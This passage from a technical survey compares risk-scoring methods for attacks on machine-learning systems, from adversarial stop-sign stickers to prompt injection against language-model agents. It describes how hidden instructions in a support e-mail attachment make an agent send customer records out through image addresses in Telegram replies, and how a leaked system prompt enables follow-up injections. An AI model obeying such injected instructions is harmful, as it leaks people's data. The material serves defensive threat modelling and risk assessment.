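These factors suit machine learning fairly well. Knowledge of the target covers the difference between white-box and black-box attacks, and a query limit would fit under the window of opportunity. In an attack tree, adding up the points for two steps can count an expert twice when one expert could carry out both, so it is safer to rate complete attacks and take the one with the lowest total.

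None of the factors measures how often the attack succeeds, so stickers that fool the classifier every time get the same total as stickers that fool it one time in ten, unless the analyst adds time for the failed attempts.

### Trying to reproduce an attack

An analyst can estimate the time and expertise an attack requires by attempting it. Hamon and Junklewitz, in *Exploring the Feasibility of Physical Adversarial Attacks*, did this for a road-sign attack at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and presented the results at the ECAI 2023 conference. They examine whether an analyst can reproduce the attack from the paper that describes it and the accompanying code, and whether an attacker could apply it in the real world, but they do not award points.

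They chose the white-box version of GRAPHITE, an attack that computes patches for road signs. GRAPHITE starts with a patch that typically covers the whole image, then repeatedly cuts away the areas that matter least and recomputes the rest until the attack no longer works. It tests each patch on 100 altered versions of the picture, which simulate changes in conditions such as viewpoint and lighting. The target was a classifier trained on GTSRB, the same dataset of German road signs that Yamaguchi and Aoki used.

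Reproducing the attack took considerable programming. Some settings appeared only in the published code, which also had technical faults, so Hamon and Junklewitz wrote their own version. Its patches fooled the classifier in 75.4% of the simulated views, close to the published 77.5%. With a different set of simulated changes, the success rate fell to 55.0%, so the attack may partly depend on the changes in its default settings.

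More demanding simulations reduced the success rate further, to 23% when only the perspective changed and to between 7% and 18% when the simulations also rotated and recoloured the patch and changed the picture's brightness and saturation. The researchers then printed patches on ordinary paper and stuck them on a real stop sign in a laboratory. Changes in lighting made fairly little difference, but a small camera adjustment could make the attack succeed or fail.

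Hamon and Junklewitz could not establish a stable process for producing robust physical patches, despite their expertise in AI and security. They had limited time, and a determined attacker might spend longer. Even so, they think these difficulties should lower the estimated threat, especially since an attacker might get a similar effect by altering a sign at random.

This comes close to measuring AT4EA's frequency value. Two researchers and one attack are too few to give a number, but their experience makes 0.7 look high for a physical method. It also shows that the value is ambiguous. Hamon and Junklewitz got the program to run but could not turn its output into reliable patches. If the frequency value covers only the programming, the error rate has to reflect the problems with printing and placement, which an experiment on digital images cannot measure. Coding agents have probably made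 the programming easier since 2023, but they don't make it easier to attach a patch to a sign accurately.

### Weights from expert comparisons

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) rely on expert judgement in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. They wanted a severity score for attacks on machine learning, similar to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for ordinary software flaws. They used the analytic hierarchy process, in which experts compare two criteria at a time, because experts find it hard to weigh many at once.

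For example, they ask experts whether it is harder for an attacker to get data resembling the training data or access to the system's sensors, and by how much, on a nine-level scale. To limit the number of questions, they arrange the criteria in a hierarchy, and the experts compare only criteria at the same level. The four main categories are the attacker model (what the attacker can access and knows), impact, complexity and performance.

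To see how the answers become weights, suppose an expert considers the model file 3 times as hard to obtain as the training data, and the training data 3 times as hard to obtain as similar public data. To be consistent, the expert should consider the model file 9 times as hard to obtain as the public data. The weights are then in the proportion 9:3:1, or 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. A consistency ratio measures how far the answers are from perfect consistency. It is 0 if the expert's answer for the model file and the public data is 9, about 0.03 if it is 5, and about 0.48 if it is 1. Bitton and colleagues asked the experts to revise their answers whenever the ratio was above 0.1.

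Eight experts completed the questionnaire. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Bitton and colleagues consider strong. The experts thought the model file was the hardest to obtain and rated access to sensors and to similar data as easy. An attack's severity is the weighted average of the scores for its criteria. The most severe attacks included evasion attacks that need only the model's decisions, evasion attacks through a proxy trained on similar data, and model extraction. Poisoning scored relatively low because the attacker needs write access to the training data.

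A weighted average lets a strength on one criterion make up for a weakness on another, so an attack that depends on a model file nobody can obtain still gets credit for its impact and success rate. If the values are multiplied instead, one impossible step reduces the result to zero. The experts also gave the attacker model more weight than the success rate. In AT4EA, by contrast, halving every error rate halves the attack probability. Agreement between the experts does not show which approach is better, because they may well have formed their views from the same research papers.

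### Attack graphs generated from a network

Bitton and colleagues also reduce the work of drawing the attacks by extending MulVAL, an open-source program that generates attack graphs from network scans and vulnerability databases. These graphs work much like attack trees. Facts, such as "the attacker can run programs on this server", are OR nodes, and the rules that lead to them are AND nodes. Several attacks can share a node, such as query access, whereas AT4EA's trees need a separate copy of it for every scenario.

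The MulVAL extension adds rules that describe models, their training data, and the jobs that process this data and move it between computers. MulVAL could already represent an attacker changing a file, but it could not distinguish a model's training data from an ordinary file. With the new rules, an analyst can trace an attack from an ordinary software flaw on one server to a poisoned model on another.

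This approach suits attacks that go through a company's network. A network scan can't detect a roadside stop sign, so the analyst would have to enter the attacker's access to it by hand. The rules also need regular updates, as AT4EA's matrix does when researchers publish new methods.

### Success rates from published papers

Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, aim to let developers assess their own system without running any attacks. FRAME is a largely automated method that covers nearly 80 types of attack, including poisoning and data theft. Five of the types are evasion attacks. It works in five steps:

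1. The developers complete a questionnaire about their system and one chosen attacker, such as a customer or an employee. Four questions identify the kind of system, 18 concern the feasibility of attacks, and 11 concern the damage. ChatGPT rewords the questions to fit the system. The answers on feasibility and damage become scores from 0 to 1.
2. A table drawn up with experts lists the feasibility factors relevant to each attack. These include the feedback that the model returns, access to similar data and the checks on incoming data. FRAME multiplies the scores of the relevant factors, once for digital attacks and once for physical ones.
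3. FRAME rescales these products so that the easiest attack gets 1 and the hardest gets 0.
4. It looks up success rates for similar attacks on similar systems in a dataset of published results.
5. It combines feasibility, success rate and damage into a risk score from 0 to 10.

If F is the product from the second step, the third step is

scaled feasibility = (log(F + ε) − min) / (max − min)

Here min and max are the lowest and highest values of log(F + ε) across all attacks, and the small number ε keeps the logarithm defined when F is zero.

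For digital and physical attacks separately, the likelihood L is the scaled feasibility times the success rate. The final score is

risk = 10 × [1 − (1 − L_digital) × (1 − L_physical)] × impact

The impact rises with the number and severity of the harms the attack can cause. For an attack with a digital likelihood of 0.72, a physical likelihood of 0.2 and an impact of 0.8, the score is 10 × (1 − 0.28 × 0.8) × 0.8, or about 6.2.

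FRAME also sets scores to zero by rule for white-box attacks if the attacker has neither complete knowledge of the model nor full access to its workings, and for attacks that use confidence scores if the system does not reveal them. The second rule makes a distinction that AT4EA's matrix lacks.

The rescaling in the third step makes the effect of a tenfold difference in feasibility depend on ε, an arbitrary technical constant. Suppose that F is 0.1 for the easiest attack, 0.01 for another, and 0 for the hardest. The middle attack gets a scaled feasibility of about 0.52 with ε = 0.001, and 0.80 with ε = 0.000001. The rescaling also gives the easiest attack a score of 1, however hard it is. If the developers make every attack ten times harder, the scores may hardly change, so FRAME is better suited to ranking the attacks on one system than to comparing two systems.

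### Where FRAME's success rates come from

Shapira and colleagues built their dataset from papers published since 2010 in selected conferences and journals. They had ChatGPT-4o extract the details of each attack, including its success rates in digital and physical tests. They checked 50 random records by hand and rated their accuracy at 0.8 on average. Computer vision accounts for 56% of the papers and cybersecurity for 21%. Digital attacks had higher success rates than physical ones in every domain.

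If the dataset contains exact matches for an attack and a system, FRAME uses only those. Otherwise, it relaxes the criteria step by step and takes an average that gives closer matches more weight. For example, if the closer matches average 50% and have twice the weight of looser ones averaging 80%, the estimate is 60%.

Averaging published attack success rates, as FRAME does, takes much less work than running experiments, and a developer can do it before the system exists. But published rates mostly come from laboratories, and attacks often succeed much less on deployed systems. Researchers are also more likely to publish attacks that work. FRAME's averages are therefore probably too high, even if the rates are extracted correctly from every paper.

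### Six systems and what the experts thought

Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real systems from different organisations. Developers and researchers who work with each system completed the questionnaire. The last column below is how accurately the ranking reflected real risks, according to three experts who discussed each case together:

| System | Attacker | Top-ranked attack | Risk | Experts' rating |
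|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of product reviews | buyer | evasion by repeated queries | 5.984 | 9/10 |
| Malware filter for e-mail | outside sender | evasion by repeated queries | 7.48 | 9/10 |
| Traffic steering in a mobile network | malicious devices | backdoor through poisoned data | 7.0 | 10/10 |
| Choice of product images | seller | evasion by repeated queries | 7.48 | 8/10 |
| Beam control on a satellite | malicious devices | evasion by repeated queries | 7.389 | 10/10 |
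| Relevance of search results | seller | evasion by repeated queries | 5.984 | 8/10 |

Shapira and colleagues report that the developers agreed with FRAME's priorities in all six cases. The experts' ratings of the individual attacks in each top five averaged 9.2 out of 10 for accuracy and 8.9 for relevance.

These ratings are high, but the test was easy to pass. The experts judged a ranking that FRAME had already produced, and people tend to find a plausible list convincing. The developers judged a ranking based on their own answers. A more informative test would have had the experts rank the attacks themselves, then compared their rankings with FRAME's. The study also did not compare FRAME with a simpler method, such as always putting evasion first, which would have picked the top attack in five of the six cases.

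Two systems have a top score of 7.48, and two have 5.984, exactly 80% of 7.48. This would happen if FRAME used a success rate of 74.8% for all four, evasion was the easiest attack in each, and the developers rated the damage as 1 in two cases and 0.8 in the others. The systems handle text, images and e-mail, so a shared success rate would mean that FRAME's matching to similar systems is rather coarse. Nobody outside the project can check this explanation, because the developers' answers are confidential.

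The experts suggested adding one question to the questionnaire, about how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring may detect attacks that need many. AT4EA already has a value for this.

Shapira and colleagues also show how to update the scores after a defence. For adversarial training, they multiply the risk of each affected attack by its success rate against retrained models. With a rate of 30%, the top score for product reviews falls from 5.984 to 1.795. But the original score already includes a success rate, so the rule counts success twice. If the original rate was 74.8%, replacing it with 30% would give a score of 2.4. The rule also cannot raise a score, although adversarial training made Yamaguchi and Aoki's shop classifier more vulnerable to one query-based method.

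### The stop-sign stickers under three methods

The methods differ in where their values come from:

| Method | Success rates | Difficulty | Who supplies the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT4EA | experiments on the system's own classifier | frequency value, step probabilities | the analyst |
| ASRA-Q | none | yes or no for each condition | experts prepare, developers answer |
| Attack potential | none | points for five factors | the analyst |
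| Hamon and Junklewitz | reproduction of a published attack | obstacles met along the way | the researchers |
| Bitton and colleagues | one criterion among several | weights from comparisons | eight experts |
| FRAME | published papers | scores for feasibility factors | the developers, with an expert-built table |

The sticker example shows how much this can matter. An outsider who wants to make a car misread a stop sign can compute the stickers on the car's own model or on a proxy. The version using the car's own model had a value of 0.80 × 0.7 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0028 in the earlier AT4EA example. For the proxy version, 0.19 is a reasonable error rate because it is close to RP2's published transfer rate. With a probability of 0.1 each for training a good proxy and placing the stickers, the value is 0.19 × 0.7 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0013.

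For the attack potential, plausible points on the ISO/SAE 21434 scale are:

| Factor | Car's own model | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | up to six months: 17 | up to a month: 4 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the target | confidential: 7 | public: 0 |
| Window of opportunity | easy: 1 | easy: 1 |
| Equipment | specialised: 4 | standard: 0 |
| Total | 35 | 11 |

FRAME's rules give the first version a zero because an outsider does not have complete knowledge of the model. The proxy version is probably the easiest physical attack open to this attacker, so its scaled feasibility would be 1. The risk is about 5.2 if the damage has the maximum score and the published success rate is 51.6%, the average for the sticker methods that Wang and colleagues later tried on real cars. This assumes the attacker cannot alter the camera feed, so only the physical part counts.

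| Method | Car's own model | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| AT4EA | 0.0028 | 0.0013 |
| Attack potential | 35 points, very low feasibility | 11 points, high feasibility |
| FRAME | 0 | 5.2 out of 10 |

AT4EA rates the attack with the car's own model as about twice as likely to succeed as the one with a proxy, while the other two methods strongly favour the proxy. In AT4EA, the higher error rate outweighs the difficulty of obtaining the model. The attack potential does not include the error rate, so only the difficulty affects the rating. FRAME turns the difficulty into a condition that this attacker fails to meet, so the attack with the car's own model scores zero. It could score above zero if the analyst chose an employee with full access to the model as the attacker. AT4EA instead combines outsiders and employees in a single probability of 0.05.

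None of the three ratings is very stable. Hamon and Junklewitz's experience suggests that a month may be too short for the proxy stickers. If the attacker needs three months, the ISO/SAE 21434 total rises from 11 to 24, and the feasibility falls from high to low. On the finer time scale of ISO/IEC 18045, three months count for only 10 points, and the total is 17. FRAME's score depends just as heavily on the success rate, and would fall from 5.2 to 0.7 with the 6.67% that Wang and colleagues found on commercial cars.

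An advantage of the attack potential is that it also works for attacks without any machine learning. Putting a bag over the stop sign takes a few minutes and no expertise, so it gets a single point, for the window of opportunity. Neither FRAME nor AT4EA can rate this attack. However, the ISO/SAE 21434 scale rates both the bag and the proxy stickers as highly feasible, so reporting only the level hides the difference between the bag's 1 point and the stickers' 11.

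The points could be listed beside a measured error rate instead of replacing it, as suggested earlier for the hours of programming in AT4EA. For the proxy stickers, the entry might be "11 points, works on one of the four cars tested". A manufacturer could then see that the attack takes modest effort and that its success depends mainly on the car.

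## Attack trees for language-model agents

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker inserts their own instructions into the text that a language model reads. They can type the instructions into a chat or, in indirect prompt injection, hide them in content that the model processes for someone else, such as a web page or an e-mail. Indirect injection works because the model receives the user's request and the content as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell instructions from data.

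If a model only summarises e-mails, an attacker who injects instructions can achieve little more than a false summary. An agent, however, is a language model that works through a task by calling tools. It may be able to run commands, query a database and send messages, and injected instructions can make it do any of these. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) compares this to code injection, where the attacker's code runs with all the permissions of the program it enters. The harm therefore depends on what the agent can do after the injection, and an attack tree has to show those actions.

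### How MATRA builds and rates a tree

MATRA is a method for assessing one particular agent in one particular setting. The analyst lists what the owner could lose, such as a customer database, and asks how bad it would be if someone read it, changed it or made it unavailable. The answers are low, moderate or high. The most serious outcomes become the roots of attack trees with four levels:

- **Impact:** the harm at the root, such as "customer records leak".
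- **Objectives:** what has to happen for this harm to occur, such as taking control of the agent and getting the data out. The root is an AND node, so every objective must succeed.
- **Techniques:** general ways to achieve an objective, such as indirect prompt injection. The analyst looks these up in public catalogues, including ATLAS.
- **Vectors:** the concrete entry points in this system, such as hidden text in a support e-mail. One working vector is enough for an objective.

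MATRA's fixed levels lead from the damage to a specific place in the system. AT4EA also has fixed levels, but they sort attacks by the properties of the machine-learning method.

The analyst gives each vector two ratings. The first, capability fit, compares the attacker's skill with the skill the vector requires. For a low-skill attacker, the fit is high if the vector requires low skill, moderate if it requires moderate skill and low if it requires high skill. The second is the chance that the attack succeeds despite existing defences, which is high if there are no defences. A lookup table combines the two ratings into a likelihood.

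Each objective gets the highest likelihood among its vectors, and the root gets the lowest likelihood among its objectives. Risk is likelihood times impact, each scored 1 for low, 2 for moderate and 3 for high, so the maximum is 9.

### The customer-data case

Van hamme and colleagues apply MATRA to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. In their scenario, a developer working alone runs an online booking platform and lets the agent answer customers' e-mails. The agent takes instructions from the developer through the messaging app Telegram and can run commands on the developer's computer, including queries to the live database.

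A malicious customer sends a support e-mail with hidden instructions in an attachment. They tell the agent to look up other customers' records and send them out. This requires little skill, and the agent is supposed to read customers' e-mails, so the likelihood of taking control of it is high whatever the developer does about the rest of the system. The ways of getting the data out have these remaining chances of success:

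| Way out | No defences | Network sandbox | Sandbox, allow-list and output cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload by shell command | high | low | low |
| E-mail | high | high | low |
| Image address in a Telegram reply | high | high | low |
| Link in a Telegram reply | moderate | moderate | low |
| **Risk at the root** | **9** | **9** | **3** |

The agent puts customer data into the address of an image on the attacker's server. Telegram loads the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker without a click. An ordinary link would send the data only if the developer clicked it.

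The sandbox is a container without network access, but only shell commands run inside it. The agent sends e-mails and Telegram replies from outside. Since an objective takes the maximum over its vectors, closing one route out doesn't lower the objective's rating while another route is still rated high. The allow-list restricts whom the agent can e-mail, and output cleaning strips its replies of addresses that contain data. With all three defences, even the most likely route has a low likelihood. The minimum at the root is then also low, and the risk is 1 × 3 = 3. If the developer left out any of the defences, the risk would go back to 9.

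The final 3 may be too optimistic. The attacker is a customer, so an allow-list that includes customers lets the agent send the stolen records to the attacker as a reply, while one that excludes customers stops the agent from doing customer support. OpenClaw's browser also runs outside the sandbox. If injected instructions can make it open an address that contains customer data, neither the allow-list nor the output cleaning would prevent the leak.

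### The minimum and the product

AT4EA multiplies the values of steps that must all succeed, while MATRA takes their minimum. If taking control of the agent and getting the data out each have a probability of 0.5, the product is 0.25 and the minimum is 0.5. The product is correct if the two steps are independent. The minimum is the highest possible joint probability, and it is correct if success at the harder step guarantees success at the easier one.

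For prompt injection, the probability that every step succeeds may be closer to the minimum of the steps' probabilities than to their product. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction to look up records will probably also obey one to send them. But if the attack depends on the developer clicking a link, that click is a separate event, so the product makes more sense.

Splitting one step into two equally likely ones can make an attack look ten times harder in AT4EA, but it also doesn't change the minimum. However, the minimum doesn't reflect better defenses against any objective except the least likely one. If getting the data out is already unlikely, a model that resists injection better leaves the risk at 3, even though the attack has become less likely.

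Van hamme and colleagues warn that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact, because it takes the maximum and so gives ten moderate paths the same value as one. They recommend examining all feasible vectors as well as the easiest path.

### A mistaken database change

Some trees in MATRA have no attacker. In one case, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition "unpaid", so it cancels every booking older than 90 days. Customers receive false cancellation notices, the payment system tries to refund completed transactions, and the revenue reports are wrong.

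The harm again requires the model to make a mistake and the system to carry it out. Capability fit does not apply without an attacker, so the analyst estimates the likelihood of the mistake directly. Van hamme and colleagues rate this likelihood as moderate and that of execution as high, because the agent can change the database freely. The minimum of the two is moderate, so the risk is 2 × 3 = 6. Giving the agent read-only access makes execution unlikely and reduces the risk to 3.

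Read-only access also prevents the agent from doing what the developer asked. Having a person confirm each change before it takes effect, which Van hamme and colleagues also suggest, would fit this task better. Their impact rating is also debatable, because they rate accidental damage to the database as moderate but calculate the risk using the high rating for deliberate damage. With a moderate impact, the risk figures would be 4 and 2 instead of 6 and 3.

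All these ratings are expert judgements about a hypothetical deployment. Van hamme and colleagues did not carry out the attacks or compare the ratings of several analysts. They suggest using benchmark data to improve the likelihood ratings.

### Success after repeated attempts

In the customer-data case, injection gets the same high rating whichever model the agent runs on. Measured success rates would show the difference between models, and also how much an attacker gains by trying again. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The measured rates are lower:

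| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Those for the newer models come from Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and the Japanese technology site TechFeed. The security company Gray Swan was involved in both benchmarks, but they are different tests, so the rows for Opus 4.5 are not comparable with the others. The benchmark used for the newer models has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. According to TechFeed, it replaced one on which Claude models had almost no room left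 to improve.

Treating attempts as independent is a poor model because some tests are much easier for the attacker than others. Suppose Opus 4.5 is vulnerable in 61% of the tests, where each attempt succeeds with probability 0.077, and resists every attempt in the rest. These two numbers reproduce the measured rates for 1 and 10 attempts and predict 61% for 100, close to the measured 63%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation levels off at about 22%, whereas assuming independence gives 96% after 100 attempts. An analyst who has only the rates for 1 and 15 attempts should not extrapolate to 100.

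*Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of more recent test results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an attack success rate on the older benchmark of 0.1% for one attempt and "near-zero" for 100. If attempts were independent, the rate for 100 would be about 10%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

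The tree's injection leaf could hold a curve of success probability against number of attempts, like the one against number of queries for image classifiers. If the benchmark rates applied to support e-mails, a customer who sent fifteen e-mails would succeed with probability 0.20 against an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.02 against one running on Opus 5, but both agents would have a risk of 9 on MATRA's scale.

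However, the rate depends on how the agent receives the hidden text. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with additional safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 test scenarios. If these scenarios were a random sample, up to about 2% of similar ones could still be vulnerable.

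Which model is safest can also depend on the benchmark. On Gray Swan's test, Sol is the most robust of the three GPT-5.6 models, with an attack success rate of 20.0% after 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives averages from OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, where the order is reversed: 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. A developer choosing a model for customer support would ideally test all three on support e-mails.

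The analyst also has to check what counts as a success. In a Gray Swan competition with 272,000 attempts, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. If the action is sending data out, a success rate measured this way already covers both objectives in the customer-data tree, so multiplying it by a probability of getting the data out would count that step twice. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) argues for tracking injections stage by stage instead of recording only whether the attack succeeded. This would give an analyst a separate value for each objective.

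### Attack graphs for several agents

MATRA's case study has only one agent. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) covers applications in which several agents pass work to one another. It extends MulVAL, the attack-graph program that Bitton and colleagues also extended. The analyst enters the agents, the connections between them, the model each one runs on and any missing safeguards. MulVAL then applies rules such as "if an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection and passes its output to an agent with internet access, that agent may be vulnerable too".

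The vulnerabilities come from a database that Gandhi and colleagues started for this purpose, with 44 records on 37 model versions. The records draw on three papers and the team's own attacks, and include success rates where available. Like FRAME, ATAG can therefore work without new experiments, but a record for one model version is of little use for predicting how vulnerable the next will be. For instance, the attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts is less than half the rate against Opus 4.8.

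ATAG multiplies the risks of everything a step requires, and takes the highest value when several steps lead to the same goal. If an attack has to get past three agents and succeeds against each with probability 0.64, ATAG gives the path 0.64³ = 0.26, while MATRA, which takes the minimum, would give it 0.64. If all three agents run on the same model, an injection that succeeds against one may well succeed against the others, and 0.26 is then too low.

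Gandhi and colleagues tested ATAG on two applications they attacked themselves:

- In a trip planner with three agents, an instruction in the travel request tells the agents to favour a particular blog. Hidden text on the blog recommends a place chosen by the attacker, and the finished itinerary sends the traveller there.
- In an e-mail responder with five agents, the attacker's first e-mail gets an agent to reveal its instructions. The attacker uses them to write another e-mail, which makes the system reply with excerpts from confidential messages.

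The generated graphs contained all the steps of both attacks, so the program can represent them, but Gandhi and colleagues had written the rules for these attacks. They report no tests on attacks the rules were not written for and no count of false alarms.

The e-mail responder's rule for leaking confidential messages shows why such a test matters. The rule requires that the system can also leak its instructions, so if a developer fixed only the instruction leak, the message leak would disappear from the graph too. But an attacker who guessed how the system works could send the malicious e-mail without first extracting the instructions.

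### Trees written by language models

Analysts can also let language models write the trees. *THREATFOREST* (Leo, Dykyi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services that reads an application's source code, lists threats and builds attack trees for them. For each step, the system looks up the most similar technique in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and suggests a defence. People can correct the results at three points in the process. The system is meant for cloud software in general, but one of its seven test applications was a chatbot.

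ThreatForest produced an average of 240 attack steps per application. Three language-model raters scored the results from 0 to 1, and another model checked their scores and could only confirm or lower them. Leo and colleagues also had the same model that powers ThreatForest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, do the whole job in a single run without the separate stages:

| | ThreatForest | Single run |
|---|---|---|
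| Threats | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Matching steps to techniques | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Defences | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Overall | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Attack steps per application | 240 | 87 |
| Cost per application | $7.78 | $1.33 |

The simpler approach scored higher overall and cost about a sixth as much, but it found far fewer steps, and the depth of its trees varied more between applications. ThreatForest is weakest at matching steps to the catalogue, which it does with a small model that compares their wording. In the chatbot's tree, for example, it matched "insider holds permissions to the database" to a technique for running code on cloud services. The raters accepted only 29% of its matches.

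The matching errors can also affect the probability of success that ThreatForest gives each step, because that probability depends partly on how similar the step's wording is to the matched technique. Similar wording is not evidence that an attack works, especially when most of the matches are wrong. Leo and colleagues did not test these probabilities against real attacks.

The raters also found exaggerated claims and references to components that the application did not have, but Leo and colleagues did not measure how often the system produces fabricated content. The chatbot had twelve threats but only nine trees, so at least three threats had no tree. Because the system builds each tree separately, a step that serves several threats is repeated in their trees with no link between the copies.

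The scores come from language models judging a language model's work. A judge from a different model family was within one level of the panel on 97.6% of the graded judgements, but matched it exactly only about half the time. Human experts were to review the scores afterwards, but the published figures do not depend on their review. Leo and colleagues also did not compare the trees with ones that experts had drawn for the same applications, a comparison that would have shown how many attacks the system missed.
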